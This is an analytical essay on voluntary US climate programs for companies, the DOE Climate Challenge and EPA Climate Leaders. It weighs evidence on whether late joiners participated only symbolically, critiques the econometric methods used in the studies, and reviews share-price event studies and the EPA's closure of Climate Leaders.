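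Delmas and Montes-Sancho give a good reason why efficiency could not have been the early joiners' only motive. A utility can burn its fuel more efficiently without publicly signing an agreement with the government, whereas a hospital has to adopt quality management to benefit from it.

The results also differ from Tolbert and Zucker's second stage, in which an organization's characteristics stopped predicting what it did. Late joiners in the Climate Challenge had more subsidiaries and had invested less in pollution controls than the utilities that stayed out.

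Other researchers have questioned the division between efficiency and legitimacy. A 2005 study by Pratima Bansal linked media pressure to companies' early disclosure of environmental practices. Kennedy and Fiss (2009) re-examined hospitals' adoption of quality management and argued that early adopters wanted to look good as well as perform better, while later adopters were more concerned with avoiding losses. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's earlier working paper also allowed that late joiners might want a program's technical benefits as well as its legitimacy.

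*Made to Fit* (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010) proposes that organizations change a practice as it spreads to suit their technology, culture and politics. On this view, a latecomer that adopts only part of a practice may have kept the part that works for it. This explanation matters less for the Climate Challenge, because the utilities wrote their own commitments and could have tailored them from the start.

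The theory and the utility results are easier to reconcile if there are different kinds of pressure. A regulator that deals with a utility every year may notice whether it keeps its promises, while a campaigner who checks a list of members will notice only whether it signed. Early joiners seem to have faced more of the first kind, which could explain why they had better results even though they were under more pressure. Delmas and Montes-Sancho make a similar argument about scrutiny, though they did not measure how closely anyone checked individual utilities.

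### When signing without acting pays

A hypothetical example, with invented figures in millions of dollars, shows why the chance of being checked matters so much. Recognition as a member is worth 4 to a firm, and signing and filing reports costs 1. If someone exposes the firm for doing nothing, the damage to its reputation costs 10. The example leaves out the benefit of avoiding regulation because one firm's choice barely affects it.

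Suppose the required cuts would cost one firm 2, because it has already started making them, and another firm 5, because it hasn't. The table shows what each would gain by joining rather than staying out.

| Response | Firm with cheap cuts | Firm with expensive cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join and improve | 1 | −2 |
| Join without improving, 5% chance of exposure | 2.5 | 2.5 |
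| Join without improving, 25% chance of exposure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Join without improving, 40% chance of exposure | −1 | −1 |

When the chance of exposure is 5 percent, both firms do best by signing and doing nothing, because the expected damage of 0.5 is less than either would have to spend on cuts. At 25 percent, the firm with cheap cuts does better by making them, while the other still signs and does nothing. At 40 percent, the firm with expensive cuts stays out.

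In general, a firm prefers making the cuts to signing without acting when:

chance of exposure × damage > cost of the cuts

It prefers signing without acting to staying out when:

recognition − cost of signing > chance of exposure × damage

The first condition holds for the firm with cheap cuts once the chance of exposure passes 20 percent. For the other firm, signing without acting stops being worthwhile at 30 percent, but no amount of monitoring would make it cut emissions, because the cuts would cost more than recognition is worth to it. Monitoring therefore improves members' average performance partly by keeping out firms that would not have acted.

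The two firms roughly fit Delmas and Montes-Sancho's description of early and late joiners. Early joiners were visible utilities with cleaner records, so they needed to spend less and were more likely to be caught if they didn't follow through. Late joiners needed to improve more and attracted less attention. The Climate Challenge did little to make exposure more likely for either group because it relied on the utilities' own reports.

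Andrew King, who has studied the chemical industry's self-regulation program, lists the features of more successful programs in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* These programs use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and often have third parties check it. In the example, outside checks raise the chance of exposure, while campaigners and regulators also increase the damage that follows.

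Expelling an exposed firm also takes away recognition worth 4, which raises its loss from exposure from 10 to 14. At a 25 percent chance of exposure, this would be enough to keep the firm with expensive cuts from joining. But at 5 percent, it lowers the value of signing without acting only from 2.5 to 2.3, so an expulsion rule changes very little if nobody checks.

### Why active members might tolerate inactive ones

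Active members of a voluntary program may put up with inactive ones because the program needs them all to stay, even though firms that make real cuts seem to have good reason to demand checks and expulsions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho draw this possible explanation from Lenox (2006), *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which asks how programs run by trade associations survive, given that free riding can drive other members out and cause a program to collapse.

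The Climate Challenge shows why broad membership might matter. Its members generated about 60 percent of US utilities' electricity in 1990, which helped the industry argue that it was already dealing with the problem. Expelling inactive members would have reduced that share and shown Congress that some utilities had broken their promises. The early joiners had the most to lose from expulsions because they faced the most political pressure. If they had resigned in protest, people would have noticed, and the agreement might have collapsed.

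This account is plausible, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho only suggest it and had no evidence of what early joiners thought about the others. The early joiners may not have known who was inactive, since finding out took a statistical study comparing members' emission rates with those of similar non-members.

Tolerating inactive members lowers a program's average effect. If the 21 late joiners in the sample made no extra cuts, the average effect across all 83 members would be about three quarters of the effect among the 62 early joiners. A reduction of that size would make a program look weaker but not make it useless, though it would matter much more if most members were late joiners.

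The greater danger is that active members stop making their cuts. In the example, the firm with cheap cuts gains 1 by joining and improving. If customers and regulators learn that membership means little, recognition might be worth 2.5 instead of 4, and the same firm would lose 0.5 by making the cuts. It would lose even more by signing without acting, given a 25 percent chance of exposure, so it would leave. Its departure would make membership worth still less to the remaining firms. Delmas and Montes-Sancho warn in their working paper that symbolic members can endanger a whole program in this way.

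### Different levels of membership

Recruiting better firms first may not prevent symbolic participation. The EPA often encouraged well-known companies to join its voluntary programs first, hoping they would set an example. Earlier research had suggested that adopters with good reputations put pressure on others to follow. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude from the Climate Challenge that followers may copy only the decision to join.

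They suggest offering different levels of membership according to performance, as the LEED certification system does for green buildings. In the example, a program could offer basic membership, worth 1.5, to any firm that signs, and full membership, worth 4, to firms whose cuts an outsider has verified. After paying 1 to sign and the cost of any cuts, the firm with cheap cuts would gain 0.5 from basic membership and 1 from full membership, so it would make the cuts. The firm with expensive cuts would choose basic membership. It would still not cut its emissions, but it would no longer get the same recognition as a firm that did.

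Graded membership also avoids much of the conflict over expulsion. Active members can distinguish themselves without driving others out, and the industry can still show a long list of participants. The organizers need to verify only the firms that claim the higher level, which costs less than checking everyone. With a middle level, firms facing expensive cuts might make some of them, but firms that would otherwise have made the full cuts could also settle for less.

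How well this works depends on whether outsiders pay attention to membership levels. The Council on Economic Priorities criticized Virginia Power for not being a member at all. If critics check only whether a firm is a member, basic membership will satisfy them, and a firm that joins late to avoid criticism has no reason to aim for a higher level.

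## Whether the gap was caused by joining or existed beforehand

Early joiners of the Climate Challenge had lower emission rates than comparable non-members, but they may have had lower rates before the program existed. Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured emission rates from 1996 to 2000, and the early joiners signed in March 1995, so the study has no data on them from before they signed.

### Levels and changes

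The published paper describes its results as changes in emissions, but the outcome in its equation is the level of the emission rate. Suppose one utility emitted 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour every year from 1990 to 2000 and joined at the ceremony, while another emitted 0.9 tons every year and never joined. Neither utility's rate changed, but a comparison of levels would show the early joiner emitting 0.3 tons less per megawatt-hour.

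Control variables are supposed to remove differences like this. The regression adjusts for the share of electricity from fossil fuels, the age of generating units, spending on air pollution controls, the number of plants, mergers and two state policies, but not for the emission rate before the program. The fossil fuel share treats coal and gas alike. If two utilities each generate 78 percent of their electricity from fossil fuels, one from coal at 1 ton per megawatt-hour and the other from gas at 0.66 tons, their overall emission rates are 0.78 and 0.51 tons per megawatt-hour. That gap of 0.27 is more than half the size of the early joiners' coefficient (−0.486), and the controls would probably remove only part of it.

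The best evidence that the gap did not exist beforehand comes from the earlier working paper, which measured the yearly change in each utility's emission rate. This measure removes any constant difference between utilities, and early joiners still did better, with a coefficient of −0.252. But their rates may already have been falling before 1995. The coefficient is also hard to believe, because a utility that started at 0.67 tons and improved by 0.252 tons a year would have a negative emission rate within three years.

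Heo and colleagues followed power plants from 1990 to 2006, so their data allow a rough check. Over that period, members' plants emitted an average of 2,078 pounds per megawatt-hour and non-members' plants 2,155. The program's estimated effects during and after its operation account for about half of that 77-pound gap. The rest may have existed beforehand, though these are raw averages, not adjusted for other differences between the plants.

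So there are signs of selection, but the whole gap of 77 pounds is only 0.04 tons. At least at plants that burn fossil fuel, neither the program nor an earlier difference seems able to explain 0.486 tons.

### What the two-stage method needs

The two-stage method is meant to filter out utilities' private reasons for joining. It works only if some of the circumstances used to predict joining affect emissions only by making a utility more or less likely to join. Economists call these excluded variables because researchers leave them out of the emissions equation. If the Department of Energy had chosen which utilities to invite by lottery, the result of the draw would have been an ideal excluded variable.

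Delmas and Montes-Sancho used nine excluded variables, and several of them probably affect emissions in ways other than through joining. One is a utility's operating efficiency, which they write has "an important impact on a utility's profitability and environmental performance". Another is spending on regulatory cases, which can rise when a utility wants to open new plants, and new plants may well be cleaner.

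Utilities whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws tended to rely less on fossil fuels (a correlation of −0.34), as did those with high regulatory expenses (−0.37). Both variables are among those that separate early from late joiners. The second stage adjusts for the fossil fuel share, but these utilities may have differed in other ways that it doesn't account for, such as burning less coal and more gas.

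The link between politics and joining is uncertain. Heo and colleagues found that power plants in states with greener members of Congress were less likely to belong to the program, the opposite of what Delmas and Montes-Sancho found for utilities. This conflict makes congressional voting records an unreliable predictor of who joined, though it may be due to the studies' different samples and controls.

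The preferred random-effects version also assumes that a utility's permanent characteristics are unrelated to its predicted chance of joining. This is close to assuming that the controls account for all selection. A fixed-effects model avoids the assumption by comparing each utility only with itself over time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho tested for a difference between the two models' estimates and did not detect one (p = 0.44).

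That result is only weakly reassuring because the data include no observations of early joiners before they signed. A fixed-effects model therefore could not compare their emissions before and after joining either, and would have to rely on small yearly changes in their predicted probabilities.

Other environmental laws could have lowered early joiners' emissions. Federal limits on sulfur dioxide took effect at 110 power plants in January 1995, two months before the ceremony, and limits on nitrogen oxides followed in 1996. Heo and colleagues found that plants under the nitrogen oxide limits were much more likely to belong to the Climate Challenge. The limits lowered these plants' carbon dioxide emissions by an estimated 80 pounds per megawatt-hour, nearly twice the 44 pounds estimated for the program while it ran. Delmas and Montes-Sancho adjusted for spending on pollution controls, but not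 for which plants the limits covered.

### How much the late group can show

Utilities signed seven of the 18 late agreements at the end of 1995, about nine months after the launch, so some of the 21 late joiners were not very late. Moving the cut-off to the end of 1995 would leave at most 11 late agreements, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho do not report how this would change the result.

Late joiners also had less time to act. Early joiners had nearly six years between signing and the end of 2000. The late agreements left about four years on average, and the ten signed in 1997 and 1998 left less. Heo and colleagues found a significant reduction in members' emission rates only after 2000. A late joiner could have invested as much as an early joiner and still shown a smaller reduction in emissions by the end of the study.

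The study may also have counted late joiners as members before they signed. If it had counted them only from the date of signing, the predicted chance of being a late joiner should have risen as late agreements grew from seven to 18, adding about 0.9 to the first-stage coefficient for the final years. The year coefficients are all between −0.11 and 0.06, which suggests that the study labeled these utilities as late joiners throughout. If so, roughly a fifth of the late group's emissions data comes from before they joined, which would dilute any effect of joining.

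The uncertainty of the estimated difference between early and late joiners (−0.680 tons per megawatt-hour) depends partly on the covariance, a measure of how far the errors in the two estimates move together:

standard error of the difference = √(0.180² + 0.223² − 2 × covariance)

Delmas and Montes-Sancho do not report the covariance between the two estimates. If it is zero, the difference has a standard error of 0.287 and a 95 percent range from about −1.24 to −0.12. Both estimates use the same non-members as their baseline, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would narrow the range. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the standard error would fall to about 0.21.

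But the published standard errors may be too small, because the joining probabilities are estimates and some utilities share a parent company that made one decision for all of them. The paper describes no correction for either problem. If the covariance is zero and the true standard errors are just over a fifth larger than the published ones, the difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant.

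### Whether spillovers could produce the gap

Comparing members with non-members understates a program's effect if non-members also learn from it, a problem Lyon and Maxwell raised in 2007. If a program leads members to cut their emissions by 5 percent and non-members to cut theirs by 3 percent, the comparison would show an effect of only 2 percent.

Spillovers of this kind lower the estimated effects for early and late joiners by the same amount. Suppose the program led early joiners to cut emissions by 8 percent, and late joiners and non-members by 3 percent each. The study would find a 5-point effect for early joiners and none for late joiners. The 5-point gap between the groups would be real, but the program would also have reduced late joiners' emissions. They might even have learned what they needed before they signed.

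The Climate Challenge offered some technical help and information sharing but had little money for either, so large spillovers of know-how seem unlikely. Even large spillovers can't explain why early joiners did better than late joiners.

Sales of power plants could produce a gap without reducing total emissions. If an early joiner sold a coal plant to a late joiner, the first utility's emission rate would fall and the second's would rise, even though the plant's own emissions had not changed. The study adjusted for mergers but not for sales of individual plants. There is no evidence that such sales caused the result, but utilities sold plants during the restructuring of the late 1990s.

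### Reported cuts and measured emissions

The Climate Challenge study has a clear advantage over the program's own publicity because it used utilities' actual emissions instead of the reductions they claimed. Kim and Lyon (2011) showed how much this difference matters in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, a study of the Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, 1605(b), which Climate Challenge members had agreed to use.

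*Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) notes that a company could report on only some of its projects and choose what to compare itself with. Reported cuts in direct emissions rose from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004.

Suppose repairing one plant cuts a utility's emissions by 100,000 tons, while its other plants emit 500,000 tons more. The utility can report only the repair, so the registry shows a cut of 100,000 tons even though the utility's total emissions rose by 400,000.

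Kim and Lyon first modeled how a company decides what to cut and what to disclose, given its economic and political incentives. They then compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions, and found that utilities reported selectively, which let them claim reductions while their emissions rose. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, emissions increased at about 60 percent of the participating companies, while non-participants tended to reduce theirs.

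Total emissions can rise just because a utility is growing. Morgenstern and his co-authors describe a 2007 version of the study that also looked at carbon intensity (emissions relative to output). Using a two-stage model, it found that participants tended to be larger, with higher and faster-growing emissions, but that participation had no measurable effect on carbon intensity.

This is good evidence that members' self-reported cuts are a poor guide to what they did, and it fits the idea that some companies joined for appearances. But the comparison was between participants and non-participants, so it doesn't support a timing effect.

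### Evidence from Climate Wise and the Climate Challenge

Morgenstern and his co-authors tried to account for selection by matching members to similar non-members. They studied manufacturers in Climate Wise, an EPA program that ran from 1993 until about 2000. Companies estimated their emissions, promised specific actions and reported on their progress, and the EPA gave them publicity and technical advice. The researchers linked 377 of the 671 participants to confidential census records, which gave them data on 2,311 plants.

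The study estimated each joining plant's chance of joining that year from its size, growth and energy bills, and in some versions also its industry and region. It paired the plant with the non-member whose estimated chance was closest, then compared how the two plants' energy spending changed. This removes steady differences in spending between the plants, but not unrecorded differences, such as a manager who already planned to save energy.

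Morgenstern and colleagues concluded that Climate Wise had "at most a negligible effect on emissions". They found virtually no evidence that it affected fuel costs. Electricity costs rose by perhaps 3 to 5 percent, but the increase disappeared after two years. Energy spending is an imperfect measure of emissions, since a factory can switch from coal to gas without lowering its bill.

The matched results combine companies that joined in different years, so they do not test timing. The table shows simpler regressions that the researchers ran separately for each year of joining. These compare members' change in energy costs with that of non-members, from the year before joining to two years after. A value of −0.05 means members' costs fell by about 5 percent relative to non-members' costs. Standard errors are in brackets.

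| Year joined | Climate Wise, fuel | Climate Wise, electricity | 1605(b) registry, fuel | 1605(b) registry, electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.06 (0.02) | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.09 (0.03) |
| 1995 | 0.06 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.04) | −0.06 (0.08) | 0.06 (0.06) |
| 1996 | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.20) | −0.17 (0.14) |
| 1997 | −0.04 (0.05) | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.14 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.05) |
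| 1998 | −0.04 (0.04) | 0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.09) | 0.04 (0.06) |
| 1999 | 0.55 (0.14) | 0.05 (0.12) | 0.09 (0.11) | 0.05 (0.07) |

Climate Wise shows no advantage for early joiners. Electricity costs rose significantly at plants that joined in 1994 but did not change significantly in later groups. The 1994 result is doubtful because the 809 plants in that group belonged to at most eight companies. The large fuel increase for the 1999 group comes from only 96 plants, and the researchers suspect an outlier or a fault in the model.

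The registry's electricity results look more like those of the Climate Challenge. Manufacturers that first reported in 1994 lowered their electricity costs by about 9 percent relative to non-members, and no later group had a significant reduction. This is weak evidence of a timing effect, because it appears in only one of the four columns and the regression does not correct for unobserved reasons for joining.

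Morgenstern and colleagues also tried a two-stage correction related to the one in the Climate Challenge study. The estimated effect of Climate Wise on electricity costs then ranged from an 82 percent increase for companies that joined in 1994 to a 76 percent decrease for those that joined in 1999. They distrusted these figures, largely because the variables assumed to affect joining but not costs, such as distance to the nearest regional EPA office, barely predicted who joined. The Climate Challenge study had better predictors of joining, so its estimates should be more stable, but those predictors may affect emissions directly.

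Heo and colleagues' draft on the Climate Challenge discusses free riding at length but does not separate early from late joiners. Older plants were more likely to belong to the program and emitted more per megawatt-hour, so the draft concludes that they tended to free ride. But the link between age and emissions comes from all the plants in the sample, including non-members. Showing free riding would require evidence that old members did no better than old non-members.

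The draft's estimates do not support its statement that members' total emissions rose relative to non-members', at least for the average plant. In the model, the program's effect while it operated is 0.166 minus 0.013 times the logarithm of a plant's electricity output. That logarithm averaged 13.76 for members' plants, so the effect is about −0.01, a reduction of around 1 percent. The estimates show an increase only for smaller plants.

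### A design that could separate timing from selection

A better study would compare each utility's emissions before and after it joined, and subtract the change at similar utilities that had not joined. In a single equation:

Emission rate = utility constant + year constant + E × (early joiner, after signing) + L × (late joiner, after signing) + error

The utility constant accounts for any permanent differences between utilities, including a low emission rate in 1990. The year constant accounts for changes that affected every utility. E and L are then the effects of joining for early and late joiners. The table uses invented emission rates to show how much including these constants can change the estimated effects.

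| Group | Before | After | Difference from non-members afterwards | Change compared with non-members' change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early joiners | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Late joiners | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Non-members | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

Looking only at the years after joining, early joiners appear to be far ahead. Almost all of that lead existed beforehand.

Kotchen (2012), in *Climate Policy and Voluntary Initiatives*, found a similar problem in real data. He studied a Connecticut program that gave towns free solar panels if enough households signed up for green electricity. He first compared towns at the end of 2009, adjusting for size, income and education, and the results suggested that sign-up rates were 90 percent higher in participating towns. Because towns had joined at different times, he could also compare each town with itself before and after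 joining, allowing for statewide changes. The estimated effect then fell to about 40 percent, which means that more than half of the apparent effect had come from differences between the towns.

A study of the Climate Challenge would need further checks. Before signing, early and late joiners should have had trends similar to those of non-members, and researchers should compare the two groups after the same number of years in the program. Late joiners can serve as part of the comparison group until they sign. Since the early joiners all signed in the same month, the comparison utilities would also need to face similar pollution limits. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of those limits for effects of the program. Heo and colleagues had much of the data needed, including plant emissions from 1990 and utilities' signing dates.

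The small number of late joiners would remain a problem. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* used a before-and-after comparison with other plants and found that compulsory greenhouse gas reporting lowered US power plants' emission rates by 7 percent. That is about 0.05 tons when applied to the industry average of 0.69 tons. To detect a cut that small among late joiners, a study would need a standard error about one-ninth as large as the one in the Climate Challenge study.

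If joining had a smaller effect on late joiners, even precise estimates of E and L would not show why. Joining late could weaken a firm's commitment, or less committed firms could wait longer to join. To tell these explanations apart, an agency would have to invite similar firms to join on different, randomly chosen dates.

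## What the record of EPA Climate Leaders shows

Climate Leaders required more of its members than the Climate Challenge did, and the EPA checked more of what they reported. But there is much less evidence about how early and late joiners of Climate Leaders compared.

The EPA launched Climate Leaders in February 2002 with 11 companies, and 35 had joined by the end of that year. The program was part of President George W. Bush's plan to lower US emissions per dollar of economic output, and his administration promoted voluntary programs as an alternative to mandatory cuts. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (2011) counts 181 firms that had joined by the end of 2008.

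### What members agreed to do

Joining was free. According to the EPA's *Frequent Questions*, each member agreed to:

- count its emissions of the six main greenhouse gases across the whole company (the inventory)
- write a plan for collecting and managing the data
- set an "aggressive" reduction goal with the EPA's approval
- report its emissions and progress every year

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed Climate Leaders in *Climate Change* (2006). The EPA expected a firm to finish its emissions inventory and its plan within about a year of joining and to agree on a goal within two years. It gave each firm up to 80 hours of free technical help, then reviewed the firm's figures and visited at least one site. Firms could hire an outside verifier instead.

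A Climate Leaders goal had to cover at least all of a firm's US operations, run for five to ten years, and be markedly better than the EPA's projection for the firm's industry. Unlike Climate Challenge members, Climate Leaders members could not keep their promises by paying into an industry fund.

Firms measured their goals from the most recent year with data, so they could not count cuts they had made before joining, and earlier increases did not count against them. Cinergy, the utility whose 1998 emissions were 40 percent above their 1990 level, joined Climate Leaders and promised a 5 percent cut between 2000 and 2010. If it emitted about as much in 2000 as in 1998, meeting the goal would have left its emissions about a third above the 1990 level.

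Of the 38 firms that had set goals by November 2005, 19 promised to cut their total emissions, 18 to cut emissions relative to output or revenue, and one to do both. Pfizer, for example, promised to lower its emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 percent over seven years. If a company's revenue grows by half and its emissions stay the same, its emissions per dollar fall by a third, so a goal of this kind can require very little cutting. For relative goals, the EPA generally preferred physical measures, such as emissions per ton of steel.

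The program came close to testing for substantive participation by requiring each member to promise more than its industry was projected to achieve anyway. But projections can be wrong. In 2002 government forecasters expected US emissions per dollar of output to fall by 14 percent over ten years without any new policy. By 2006 they expected 17 percent, partly because of rising energy prices. A firm that promised a 16 percent reduction would have exceeded the first national projection but fallen short of the second.

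Members got publicity through press events, advertisements and published case studies. They could also use the program's logo, with the EPA's approval, as soon as they joined. A firm could therefore receive some recognition for up to two years before the EPA expected it to have a goal, and for longer if it was late in setting one.

### How far members had got by late 2005

Many firms did fall behind. The table shows what the 74 members had done by November 2005.

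| Step | Members that had done it |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted an inventory | 61 |
| Had a final inventory approved by the EPA | 11 |
| Submitted a draft data plan | 60 |
| Set a reduction goal | 38 |

Firms took an average of two years to complete their inventories, about twice as long as the EPA expected. Some of the delay was the agency's fault, because it did not finish its reporting guidelines until April 2004. Counting from that date, firms took an average of one year. Officials also blamed complicated corporate structures, missing data and staff turnover. Of the 11 firms with approved inventories, ten had submitted annual reports covering 2004.

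Thirteen of the firms that joined in 2002 still had no goal about three years later. Some companies had specific reasons for waiting. One was in a lawsuit that would probably affect its future emissions, and another faced regulation that could make an ambitious goal harder to meet. A third disagreed with the EPA about whether its inventory should include a certain type of emission.

The EPA had no written policy for members that fell behind. Officials said they could telephone a firm, send it a letter or remove it from the program, but they preferred to keep working with firms that were making an honest effort. By late 2005 the agency had not removed anyone, though one firm had left because it lacked the resources to continue, and the agency planned to send letters to two other firms. GAO recommended that the EPA write down what would happen to members that did not make progress. The agency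 did not comment on the recommendation, though its officials had said they expected to start work on such a policy soon.

The EPA's checks were better suited to finding errors in a firm's data than to showing what the program had achieved. Sixty of the 74 members also belonged to other EPA voluntary programs, so even a real cut in emissions might have had little to do with Climate Leaders. The EPA estimated in *Benefits of Partnership* that members would prevent more than 11 million metric tons of carbon equivalent a year if they all met their goals. That is about 0.6 percent of US emissions in 2002, but the estimate does not measure what firms did.

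Another review, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008), was probably about programs other than Climate Leaders, despite its broad title. According to Grist, an environmental news site, it covered 11 programs, ten of them from the Clinton years, for sources such as aluminum smelters, landfills and coal mines. Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, reported that these programs could at best cut their industries' projected 2010 emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide by less than 20 percent. The review also warned that the programs' claimed results might rest on unreliable data. That concern is relevant to any program that relies on members' reports, but it is not a finding about Climate Leaders' members.

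### The missing evidence on late joiners

None of the studies and reviews discussed here compares the emissions of Climate Leaders members by when they joined. The claim that late joiners signed up without acting therefore has much less support for this program than for the Climate Challenge, where a study found lower emission rates among early joiners but no detectable difference among late ones.

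GAO's figures on goals come closest to a comparison by date. The last row of the table is the totals minus the first two rows.

| Year joined | Firms | Had set a goal by November 2005 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 35 | 22 | 63% |
| 2003 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 2004 or 2005 | 23 | 5 | 22% |

Firms that joined in 2003 were slightly more likely to have a goal than firms that joined in 2002. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance. The 2002 firms had also joined long before the reporting guidelines were ready. Few of the newest members had a goal, but many of them had not yet been in the program for the two years that the EPA allowed for setting one, so the low share is not a sign of symbolic participation.

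Slow paperwork is also poor evidence of whether a company is cutting its emissions. A company might replace its old boilers in the first year and then spend three years counting emissions from hundreds of sites. Another might file everything on time but choose a goal it would have met without the program. The second company would look better in GAO's figures, though only the first had acted to cut its emissions.

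More than half of the 181 firms joined after March 2006, when the program had 84 members, so GAO's review came too early to include them. Their record would be hard to judge even with good data. A firm that joined in 2008 had until 2010 to set a goal, which would have run until about 2012 at the earliest, but the EPA announced in 2010 that it was winding the program down.

*Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program* (Futran, 2011) mentions that late joiners of voluntary programs tend to participate symbolically. But that statement is based on Delmas and Montes-Sancho's study of the Climate Challenge and adds no evidence about Climate Leaders.

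Researchers could probably test the idea for electric utilities, because an EPA database covers both members and non-members of Climate Leaders. According to that database, members produced nearly 18 percent of the carbon dioxide from US power generation in 2000. In most other industries, companies outside the program did not have to count their emissions before 2010, so a comparison group is hard to find.

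### What happened to members' share prices

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found that share prices fell when companies announced that they were joining Climate Leaders. If joining were a cheap way to gain recognition, it should not have harmed shareholders and might even have pleased them.

They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that would be expected from movements in the whole market. The difference is called the abnormal return:

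abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market, and the researchers estimated them from about a year of earlier trading. For example, a share with an α of 0 and a β of 1 normally rises and falls one-for-one with the market. If the market rises by 0.5 percent over three days while the share falls by 0.5 percent, the share's abnormal return is −1 percent.

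The researchers left out announcements that coincided with other major company news. For 58 firms that joined Climate Leaders, the average abnormal return was −1.0 percent over the three days around the announcement. Prices fell at 39 of the firms and rose at 19. When members later announced a specific reduction goal, prices fell by another 1.1 percent on average, though that figure comes from only 16 announcements.

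These results exclude the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. The exclusion is reasonable, but it changes the result. Across all the announcements in the study, including some by companies joining an environmental network called Ceres, the average three-day return was −0.73 percent without that autumn and a statistically insignificant −0.20 percent with it.

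Keele and DeHart (2011), in *Partners of USEPA Climate Leaders*, found more mixed results. Share prices rose by an average of 0.56 percent on the day of the announcement, but the rise was not statistically significant. Returns were significantly negative in two of the three longer periods tested around the announcement. Neither study found evidence that joining benefited shareholders in the short run.

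#### Whether investors expected real cuts

The median Climate Leaders member in Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's sample was worth $27.5 billion, so a 1 percent fall in its value would be a loss of $275 million. Signing up and filling in an inventory with free help from the EPA can't have cost nearly that much.

The researchers think members' share prices fell because investors expected the firms to spend money on reducing emissions. Prices fell further after firms announced their goals, which supports this view. Share prices did not change significantly when companies joined Ceres, whose members endorse broad environmental principles instead of setting emission targets. This also supports the researchers' view, although with only 19 companies the study could easily have missed a fall of 1 percent.

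If investors were right, many members planned to do more than just join. But the stock prices reflect only what investors expected at the time, and investors may have overestimated how much members would do. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn acknowledge that the announcement could also have revealed bad news about a company, because one that chooses to spend money on cutting emissions might have fewer profitable investments available than investors had thought.

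Joining could also have had little downside for managers even if shareholders lost money. Companies were more likely to join if shareholders had filed resolutions about climate change, and if company rules gave shareholders less power over management. The share price also fell further at companies where shareholders had less power. A manager might sign to satisfy activists or out of personal conviction, and enjoy the recognition while shareholders paid for it. The earlier example of a firm that gains by signing without acting doesn't account for this possibility because it treats the firm as a single decision-maker.

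#### Investors and regulators want different things

A company can gain legitimacy even as its share price falls, because investors care about whether a decision will make them money, while regulators care about whether the company is behaving properly. A commitment to build an expensive new plant that cuts emissions may lead investors to sell the company's shares and the EPA to praise it. A company could also please both groups with cuts that save fuel, or lose the trust of both with promises that nobody believes.

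Share prices offer a rough test of whether investors thought joining would help an industry avoid regulation. Every company in the industry would benefit, so the share prices of a new member's competitors should have risen too. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found no significant change in competitors' share prices. One more member may not have been enough to affect the odds of a new law.

When members announced their goals, competitors' share prices fell by about 0.5 percent on average. This is weak evidence, because it covers only 15 groups of competitors and the fall was not statistically significant. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that investors may have thought regulation was becoming more likely, perhaps because a company that sets a target makes a wider rule look achievable.

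#### Early and late announcements

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also divided the companies by when they joined. The table shows average abnormal returns, again excluding the autumn of 2008, with the number of firms in brackets.

| Days around the announcement | Joined 2002–05 | Joined 2006–08 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | −0.47% (24) | −0.67% (37) |
| Three | −0.73% (22) | −1.17% (36) |
| Five | −1.83% (19) | −1.28% (28) |

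Only the later group's falls are significant at the usual 5 percent level, and Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn describe the effect as stronger in those years. But the earlier group is smaller, and its average fall over five days was larger. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, the researchers found no significant difference between the two periods.

If investors had thought later members were joining only for show, they should have reacted less when those members announced they were joining. There is no clear sign that they did. This counts slightly against the idea that late joiners were less serious, but investors' guesses are weak evidence compared with emissions data.

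### Why the EPA ended the program

On September 15, 2010, the EPA announced that it would phase out its services to Climate Leaders members over the following year. FMLink's *EPA to transition Climate Leaders to state or private sector programs* (2010) lists the agency's reasons. The first national rule requiring greenhouse gas reporting had taken effect that January, and several states and nonprofit groups now ran programs that could serve the same companies. The EPA wanted to use its resources to help companies learn from the data reported under the new rule.

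When the EPA closed Climate Leaders, it did not say that members had failed to cut their emissions, so the closure is not evidence that participation was symbolic. However, replacing voluntary reporting with a legal requirement did remove one of the program's main purposes.

Futran interviewed nine representatives of former member companies and four EPA employees for a master's project. Some also suspected a political motive, believing that the Obama administration wanted to look tougher on the environment and saw Climate Leaders as too friendly to industry. They said that the staff who ran the program had no say in the decision.

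Most of the companies that agreed to talk were large, profitable and already interested in environmental performance. Futran acknowledges that they may have wanted good publicity or a good relationship with the EPA. Their answers help explain what members valued but can't show what a typical member did about its emissions.

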